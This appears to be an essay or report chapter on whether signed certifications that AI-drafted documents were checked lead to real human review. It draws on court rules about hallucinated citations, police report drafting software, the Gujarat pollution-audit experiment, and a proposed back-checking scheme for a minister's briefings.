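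The Florida Supreme Court (2026), in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings*, replaced the state's varying local orders on AI with one sentence for everyone who signs a court filing. Signers already declared that they had read the document, that to the best of their knowledge there were good grounds for it, and that they were not filing it to cause delay. Since 15 June they also declare that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Lower courts may no longer add their own disclosure or certification requirements.

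Florida's new sentence is about the citations themselves, whereas much of Will's order is about what somebody did. Anyone with a law library can check whether Florida's sentence is true. It also lacks the words "to the best of the signer's knowledge", so a signer can't easily excuse a false citation by pointing to a careful procedure. Because it covers every filing, nobody can avoid it by hiding their use of AI. Item 4 on the minister's form, "Every figure matches the source cited for it", has the same strengths, while item 1, "I have read the whole briefing", has none of them.

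The phrase "accurately cited" is the weak point, because a lawyer might argue that a citation is accurate if the name, volume and page are right, even when the decision doesn't support the point. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the corrected brief still cited a real decision for an idea that does not appear in it. Will's wording for An is better here because it covers whether the authority supports the point.

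A federal judge liked Florida's approach enough to propose it for the whole federal system the next day, according to Barnes & Thornburg.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, chose not to prescribe a certificate. It updated its guidance, *Effective supervision*, on 12 June 2026 because of a court ruling on what unqualified staff may do in litigation. The short passage on AI requires appropriate human review of AI output and requires an authorised person to keep ultimate responsibility. Much of the rest of the guidance also applies to AI drafts. It calls having supervision arrangements "necessary but not sufficient" and warns that a supervisor with too many people may come to rely on formal processes. A supervisor who checks only a sample should include work that nobody asked them to look at.

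One of the SRA's invented case studies could easily be about AI. Six paralegals use a detailed template to advise clients on leases from a housing developer. The developer changes its standard terms, but nobody updates the template, and the paralegals don't realise that they need to read the leases. The supervising partner never samples their work, so the firm gives wrong advice for more than five years. A tribunal fines the firm £15,000.

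The regulator also received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the year to July 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI* (2026). In *Cork v Smith*, an English case described by the law firm DWF, the court found that a junior associate had delegated the "entire thinking process" to AI.

The Tenth Circuit will be the first federal appeals court with a certification rule for AI. From January 2027, lawyers and people who represent themselves must certify that a human has verified all the authorities and quotations they cite (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). When the court proposed the rule, its clerk said that lawyers already had to check their filings, but that the court kept receiving AI-assisted ones that nobody had checked. The certificate repeats an existing duty, so any effect will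 have to come from the reminder or the penalties. Besides imposing fines, the court may treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document or dismiss the appeal. Those penalties fall on the client, who probably had no part in checking the citations.

### Sullivan & Cromwell

Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street law firm, had more safeguards than most of these rules require. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in New York's federal bankruptcy court, in a case about winding up a Cambodian conglomerate. The motion still contained inaccurate citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*.

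Boies Schiller Flexner, a firm representing parties who opposed the motion, found the errors. Insurance Journal reports that Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, phoned the other firm to thank it and apologise. He wrote to the judge on Saturday 18 April.

In his letter, Dietderich wrote that the firm's lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use AI tools, and that the firm tracks and verifies completion, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Under the office manual, they must "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm also has a general procedure for reviewing citations. Dietderich wrote that the firm's AI policies had not been followed and that the citation review had also missed the false citations. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please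 Don’t Sanction Us’* (2026) counts roughly 40 corrections across the motion and several related documents, some of them for ordinary human errors.

The policy did not keep errors out of the motion, but Dietderich could still use it in his apology to present them as a departure from the firm's normal practice. They may well have been, though the judge could learn little from the policy about how often lawyers follow it.

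The failure of the second review is more puzzling. Suppose that ten of the corrections were for false citations, and that a reviewer who looks up citations has a 50% chance of catching each false one, independently of the others. The chance of missing all ten is then 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. More likely, the second reviewer did not look them up, or saw an earlier version. Outsiders see only the errors that survived, so the review may have removed other false citations before filing. But a reviewer who had found even one invented case would have had good reason to look up the rest.

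Public cases cannot show how often internal review works, because when a second reader catches an invented case, the draft is corrected and no judge hears about it.

*Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a California appeal decided in July 2026, shows more clearly how a required check can be missed. The lawyer said his office's protocols required a human to verify all AI output against primary sources. He added AI-supplied quotations to a brief during breaks in another trial and asked his paralegal to verify them. She had checked an earlier draft and understood that he had already verified the additions, so nobody checked them, and the other side found that some quotations were invented. According to the ruling, reproduced by Reason, the protocol would have been inadequate even if it had worked, because California's guidance requires a lawyer to do the review. The judges fined him $1,500.

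Both firms could truthfully have told an inspector that they required human verification, but it was their opponents who looked up the citations. No opponent sees a briefing that goes only to the minister, so the department would probably never learn that its second check had failed.

### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, mostly invented citations. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track all fake citations. One entry can represent one false citation or thirty.

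The total rose from around 90 to 1,333 in the year to April 2026, according to *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype* (Mukunda, 2026). It had reached 2,334 by 23 November, when Robert (2026) published an interview with Charlotin, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. But a cumulative total can only grow, so it would have looked alarming even if new cases had nearly stopped. Robert also gives the number of new cases in each quarter of 2026, which can be used to calculate a monthly average.

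| Period in 2026 | New cases | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 462 | 154 |
| April to June | 435 | 145 |
| July to September | 376 | 125 |
| October to November (incomplete) | 117 | – |

New cases fell by 19 per cent from the first quarter to the third. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools and, according to Henderson, also greater awareness of the problem. He doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

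Part of the fall may come from late reporting. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the November total leaves 944, and adding back the first quarter's 462 gives 1,406 cases by the end of March. The database held only 1,333 in late April, so at least 73 cases from before April were still missing three weeks after the quarter ended. If as many third-quarter cases were missing in November, the true figure for that quarter would be about 449 and the fall would nearly disappear. But fewer were probably missing, because the third quarter had ended seven weeks earlier.

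The worldwide figures also don't show differences between groups. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries in October and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 in just over nine months of 2026, so a quarterly decline still leaves the count for American lawyers well above the 2025 total.

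There is no obvious decline in Britain. The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker listed 76 suspected and confirmed cases in early September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 eight weeks later (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Some of the 24 additions may be older cases that he had only just found. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

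### What would show whether certification works

The courts' rules don't explain the fall in new cases very well, because the dates don't fit. New York's statewide rule took effect on 1 June and Florida's on 15 June, and the Tenth Circuit's has not taken effect. Many individual judges' orders were in force while the number of cases was climbing. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persists despite such orders. The orders may still have helped, because lawyers were also using AI more, and the number of cases might have climbed faster without them.

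The database can't show whether these rules reduce errors because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. If that number doubled while new cases stayed level, the error rate would have halved. A rule could also raise the number of recorded cases by making judges and opponents look harder. And courts often adopt a rule just after a bad run of cases, so the next few months would probably look better even without it.

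Better AI systems may stop inventing cases but still misdescribe real ones. Opponents are less likely to notice these errors, because they have to read the decision rather than just search for it. Recorded errors could therefore fall faster than actual errors.

Comparing judges within one court would avoid many of these problems. In the US District Court for the District of Colorado, the *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025) has required since 1 December 2025 that every filing before Judge Nina Wang state whether generative AI helped write it. Everyone who helped draft the filing must sign. The district has no common rule, according to Rev's *Colorado AI Rules for Lawyers*, so other judges there get filings from similar lawyers on similar subjects without her certificate. Federal courts also assign most cases to judges largely at random.

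Researchers could randomly sample filings from Wang's cases and her colleagues', before and after that date, and look up every citation. They would then also count errors that no opponent had noticed. If one filing in a hundred contained a false citation and the certificate halved that rate, they would need about 4,700 filings in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Software could do most of the looking up. The comparison might still understate the certificate's effect, because lawyers who get into the habit of checking citations for Wang may do the same for other judges.

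Florida allows a more direct test of how forms should be worded. Until June 2026, some of its circuits required AI disclosure and a certificate, and others did not. All of them now rely on the same general sentence about citations. If filings got worse in the circuits that lost their certificates, compared with those that never had them, the certificates probably helped in a way that the general sentence does not. If nothing changed, an office could reasonably drop the questions about AI from its form and keep the ones about accuracy.

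### Police reports

Lawyers at least have opponents who read their filings closely. Police reports often determine whether a case goes any further, and many defendants plead guilty before anyone compares the report with the recording.

Axon, which makes body cameras, sells Draft One, software that drafts police reports from body-camera audio. The officer fills in the gaps the software leaves, then signs an acknowledgement that they have reviewed the report and made any necessary changes. Departments can also turn on a setting that inserts obvious errors in the draft, which the officer has to remove.

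Removing a planted error is better evidence of reading than ticking a box, but an obvious error tests only whether the officer looked at the page. During a trial of AI report-writing software in Heber City, Utah, a draft said that an officer had turned into a frog, because a Disney film was playing in the background. The police caught this mistake, as anyone would have. A draft that changed "I didn't hit him" to "I hit him" would read normally. An officer who had just deleted an absurd planted sentence could still miss that change, and the signed acknowledgement would be the same whether they caught it or not.

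Draft One was also designed not to keep the original draft, so nobody could later see what the officer had changed. California now requires police to keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report, along with the officer's signed statement that the facts are true. A defence lawyer there can compare the two versions. If they are identical, the officer may still have reviewed the draft, but the lawyer has a good reason to listen to the recording.

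English judges have dealt with a different misuse, involving a victim personal statement, which tells a court how a crime has affected someone. Bot Mutiny, relaying the Guardian, describes an officer who uploaded a transcript of interviews with a mother to Microsoft's Copilot. He asked it for the most "tear-jerking" statement possible and for one that would achieve the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence, but said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. Whoever signs such a statement declares that its contents are true, but the signature doesn't show who chose the words or why, as the officer's prompt does.

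### A government report with invented references

In 2025 Australia's employment department published a review of the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The department had paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to write it. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague of his with a book she had never written. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

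The first version did not mention AI. It carried Deloitte's name, and the department had accepted and published it, so readers could reasonably assume that people in both organisations had checked it. They had no way to tell from this whether anyone had opened the sources. A revised version, published in October, disclosed that the team had used a language model. Its reference list had 127 entries, down from 141. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee.

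Rudge found the error because he knew the field and the supposed author. He was not a reviewer and had signed nothing. A competent official without his knowledge could have found it by searching a library catalogue for the book, which takes about a minute.

The department said that the review's substance and recommendations had not changed. That is reassuring if the recommendations rested on other evidence. But if a tenth of a report's references can be removed without changing any conclusion, they were probably there to make the report look well supported. A reviewer who checked only that the references existed would have missed that.

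## Change the arrangement so that a signature depends on real review

Unlike an opponent in court who finds a false citation, an official in the minister's office gains nothing by finding the wrong figure in the bus briefing. If she sends it back, she only annoys people she has to keep working with. A better-worded form wouldn't change these incentives.

An office can keep its form and change the arrangement around it, such as who picks the reviewer and whether anyone repeats the review. The best evidence that this can work comes from factories in India.

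### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with a high potential to pollute. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler chimney, and reports to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator.

The scheme had strict safeguards on paper. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could not stay with one plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

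Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping readings, just as an official with five hours can't have read forty briefings. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely looked at them. Companies asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the regulator never followed them up.

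To find out how wrong the reports were, independent engineers remeasured the same pollutants at the same places in a sample of plants. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73 per cent of plants as being between three quarters of the legal limit and the limit itself, but the engineers found only 19 per cent in that range. Auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as over the limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent.

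The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor covering for a polluter has no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring. Similarly, when an official ticks the form without reading the briefing, the minister can't use the tick to identify good briefings or bad ones.

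The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new arrangement, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of the readings. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
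- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the last quarter got 35,000.

Auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit at ordinary plants, compared with about 5 per cent at plants under the new arrangement. Even under the new arrangement, auditors reported airborne particle levels just below the limit at 39 per cent of plants, whereas the engineers found such levels at 14 per cent.

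Some audit firms audited plants in both groups at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more pollution at the plants with the new arrangement. So the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. This matters because the minister's office will probably have to rely on the four officials it already has.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants under the new arrangement than in the comparison group. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group increase the estimate, which drops to 0.11 if the most extreme 1 per cent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

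The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was only slightly over. Owners of moderately dirty plants therefore had little to fear from an honest report. An office that back-checks its reviews but does nothing with the results can expect its reviewers to show a similar lack of interest.

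The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing numbers. If plants had still hired their own auditors, auditors would have wanted a reputation for leniency even with back-checks in place. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began at the start of the second year, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, but its introduction wasn't randomised.

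The reform cost about $1,300 per plant. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300, on several strong assumptions.

### Promises without inspection

Back-checks cost money, so an office may hope that a firm promise from its reviewers can replace them. American regulators have accepted similar promises from companies that agree to police their own pollution.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when industrial facilities kept such promises. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

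*Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (Government Executive, 2008) quotes an earlier paper by the same researchers that shows how an inspector can be misled. On average, facilities that promised to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. But the researchers found strong evidence of improvement only among facilities with clean records. A regulator who looked only at the average would have expected the other facilities to improve too.

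Facilities chose whether to make the promise, so the clean ones may have been improving anyway. Even so, the pattern suggests that a signature has the least effect where an office most needs one to work. If one of the four officials has often approved briefings without really reviewing them, asking her to sign a more solemn declaration is unlikely to help much. It would make more sense to back-check everybody at first, then reduce the rate, though not to zero, for officials whose reviews prove sound.

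### Making somebody responsible for the error rate

Training is another cheap alternative, but the lawyer who signed the faulty brief in *Leiske v. Kidd* had trained colleagues himself.

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, compared training with named responsibility for a different goal, getting more women and black people into management. They combined federal employment records from 708 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002 with a survey of the programmes each had used. After a workplace introduced diversity training, the odds that a manager was a white woman or a black man did not change detectably, and the odds for black women fell by about 7 per cent. After it set up a committee to oversee diversity, the odds rose by 19 per cent for white women, 27 per cent for black women and 12 per cent for black men. After it appointed full-time diversity staff,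 the odds rose by 11 to 14 per cent.

Those percentages make the changes sound larger than they were. In the average workplace that set up a committee, the share of managers who were black women rose from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent. The study also compared each workplace with itself over time rather than running an experiment. This removes permanent differences between workplaces, but a company that had just decided to promote more women might have set up a committee in the same year. Training had better results in workplaces that also made somebody responsible, so the finding is no reason to abolish training.

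Kalev and colleagues use named responsibility to mean people whose job was to track progress over years and improve it. Federal rules required contractors to give the person in charge authority, resources and access to top management. The official who signs the bus briefing is responsible for one document, usually without any of these, so the signature only resembles that kind of responsibility. Nobody in the minister's office is responsible for how many wrong figures reach the minister in a year, or would be embarrassed if the number doubled.

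Gaube and colleagues make a related distinction between correcting individual outputs as they appear and watching results over days or weeks to find faults in the system. The second job needs somebody who can change the system. If several reviews find that the AI system misreads percentages in tables, an official can correct each briefing, but only somebody with authority over the contract can make the supplier fix the fault. Until then, officials will keep catching some of the errors and missing others.

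Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the literature on AI accountability often calls for human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. If an office made a named person responsible for its error rate, that person would ask these questions and the office would have to settle them.

### What would make reading worthwhile

Reading the average briefing and checking its ten references takes about an hour. Suppose that hour is worth £50 to the official. If nobody ever repeats her work, she saves £50 whenever she signs without reviewing, and she loses nothing unless an error comes out later.

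Now suppose that somebody back-checks 5 per cent of reviews, and that a back-check detects 80 per cent of skipped ones. The chance of detection for any one skipped review is then 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 per cent. If detection has a consequence that is as bad for her as losing C pounds, skipping costs her 0.04 × C on average. Reading pays when that is more than £50:

C > 50 / (0.05 × 0.8) = £1,250

The result depends heavily on both percentages.

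| Reviews back-checked | Skipped reviews that a back-check detects | Consequence must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | £1,250 |
| 20%, as in Gujarat | 80% | £312.50 |
| 5% | 10% | £10,000 |
| 20% | 10% | £2,500 |

An office that looked only for missed errors would get the low detection rate in the last two rows. Every plant in Gujarat emits something, so the engineers always had a number to compare with the auditor's. But most AI drafts contain no error, and even a perfect back-check of an error-free draft finds nothing, whether or not the official read it. If one draft in ten has an error, checking for missed errors can expose at most 10 per cent of skipped reviews.

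Missed faults are also poor evidence against an individual official. If 10 per cent of drafts contain a fault and a careful reviewer catches half of them, she will still miss a fault in 5 per cent of all drafts. An office that punished missed faults would punish careful reviewers half as often as people who sign without reading.

The back-check should therefore test whether the review happened, as well as whether the briefing was right. The back-checker can question the official about the briefing the next day and look at the log of sources she opened. Planted errors, subtler than those used in police reports, would also help detect skipped reviews, but someone has to make sure none of them reaches the minister.

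An honest official with a poor memory will sometimes fail even a good conversation. If 5 per cent of honest reviewers fail, the calculation has to use the difference between the two failure rates, 75 percentage points, and the consequence has to exceed £1,333.

If a back-check shows that an official signed without reviewing, the office could have her review her previous 27 briefings again instead of fining her. At an hour each, this would take time worth £1,350 to her. That is unpleasant but not ruinous, and the extra review may turn up errors that the minister is still repeating.

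The calculation assumes that the official cares only about her own time. Many officials would also hate to mislead the minister, so a smaller consequence would be enough for them. It also assumes that she has the hour to spend, but with forty briefings a week, she doesn't.

### A different week in the minister's office

With five hours each, the four officials can review at most twenty of the forty briefings. The office could reserve sign-off for briefings that contain figures the minister may repeat in public, or that the minister will use to decide how to spend money. The others would go into the folder with a label saying that an AI system wrote them and nobody has reviewed them. The minister may not like seeing that label on half the briefings, but the officials never had time to review those, and the label lets the minister see which ones they are.

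The office could assign each briefing to an official at random, so that the policy team can't choose whoever is least likely to ask questions. The office might limit the choice to officials who understand the subject, so that the rail paper doesn't go to someone who knows little about railways.

An official also has to be able to refuse to sign. At present, the head of the private office can simply give a refused briefing to another of the four. Under a better rule, the briefing would either go back to the policy team or go to the minister marked as unreviewed. The head could overrule the official only by signing in his own name. He might still do so at half past five, but he would be responsible for that decision.

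Somebody outside the chain then repeats the review for a random sample of briefings. At Gujarat's rate of 20 per cent, that is four briefings a week and about four hours' work. The back-checker might come from the department's statistics division, and shouldn't report to the head of the private office or hope to work for him. The officials know the rate but learn which briefings are in the sample only after they have signed. The back-checker starts from the original AI draft, without seeing the official's corrections, because somebody who already knows about the 4 can't show whether a second reader would have found it.

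Back-checking also gives an estimate of how many faulty drafts everybody missed, which completed forms can't provide. Suppose that after 25 weeks the back-checker has reviewed 100 drafts and found eight with faults. The officials had caught four of those eight, so they seem to catch about half. They caught six faulty drafts in all, including two that the back-checker missed. If six is about half, there were about 12 faulty drafts, and about two of them got past everybody.

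Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second. The numbers here are small, so the estimate is rough. It is probably also too low, because the method assumes that the two readers miss different things. But some faults, such as the study missing from the cycling briefing, would get past most readers and so may not appear in either count.

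The office could publish the results internally every month, giving the number of back-checks, skipped reviews, and faults by cause. It should also record which version of the AI system wrote the drafts. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that suppliers keep changing their systems after release, so an error rate from March may not apply in June. Publishing names would be a mistake, though with only four officials, people will sometimes guess them.

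### The trouble with closing the gap

Sociologists call it recoupling when practice comes back into line with a formal procedure. The people involved may not experience the change as an improvement. In *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), the sociologist Tim Hallett studied recoupling at an urban elementary school, where accountability stopped being mainly symbolic and became part of what happened in classrooms. The teachers described the result as "turmoil."

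The "myth" in Hallett's title is the kind that Meyer and Rowan described. While a procedure exists only on paper, people can use their own judgement. A good official in the minister's office may give two minutes to a ribbon-cutting note and two hours to a paper on rail franchising. Once she knows that somebody may ask about any of her briefings, she has a reason to give each the standard hour, which is more than the note deserves and less than the rail paper needs.

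The change will also cause quarrels among colleagues. The policy team will get more briefings back, often late in the afternoon, and the head of the private office will lose some control over when the folder closes. A back-checker who asks an experienced official what the evaluation found is questioning whether she really read it, even if the question is polite.

An office can reduce some of this by attaching no consequences to back-checks at first. In the first year in Gujarat, nobody had specified a penalty for inaccurate readings, and the bonus did not yet exist. Auditors under the new arrangement still reported more pollution than auditors at ordinary plants, though they may have suspected that inaccurate reports would count against them later. The minister's office could spend a few months running back-checks for information only, because it would be unwise to set a penalty before learning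 how long reviews take and how often honest people fail the conversation.

### When the back-check becomes another form

A back-checker can also sign without reading. Duflo and colleagues followed the audits for only two years and warn that the effect might weaken if back-checkers began colluding with auditors. In a ministry, the effect would probably weaken even without bribes. The statistician who back-checks four briefings a week will get to know the officials, and may start to skim after thirty good reviews.

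Adding a third person to check the second creates the same problem with the third. It would take less work to occasionally give two back-checkers the same briefing, without telling either, and compare what they find. The minister's special adviser could also pick one back-checked briefing a month and look up its references, which takes about 40 minutes. If a back-checker has agreed with the officials on everything for a year, somebody should ask whether the back-checker ever opens the sources.

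Raising the checking rate is usually better than raising the penalty. The formula gives the same result for rare checks with a large penalty as for frequent checks with a small one, but in practice a large penalty can lower the chance of detection. A statistician who has to choose between ruining a colleague's career and accepting a vague answer may well accept the answer. If that cuts detection from 80 per cent to 20, the penalty needed at a 5 per cent checking rate rises from £1,250 to £5,000, which makes the statistician even more reluctant. Officials would also have more reason to coach each other for the conversation, and the policy team might stop mentioning that an AI system had written a draft. More frequent checks take more staff time, but they allow the penalty to stay small enough for people to apply it.

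Admitting that a review didn't happen should carry no penalty. An official who writes "ran out of time, not reviewed" has told the minister something true and useful. If she is penalized as much for that as for a false signature, she will sign without reviewing the draft.

None of this helps an official who can't judge the draft. Wednesday's official spent forty minutes on the cycling briefing and would have done well in any conversation about it. If her back-checker knows no more about cycling research than she does, the second reading will probably confirm the first, and the office will have honest records of two reviews but the briefing will still be misleading. Gaube and colleagues note that catching errors depends both on whether people can detect them at all and on the reviewer's ability.

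This is partly why the engineering colleges in Gujarat were a good choice. They were certified to audit the most heavily polluting plants, so they knew at least as much as the auditors whose readings they repeated. A ministry could have a transport researcher back-check a few briefings a year in her own field and ask her mainly what was missing. Where nobody suitable is available, the official can still sign for the figures and tell the minister that nobody in the office could judge whether the evidence was complete.
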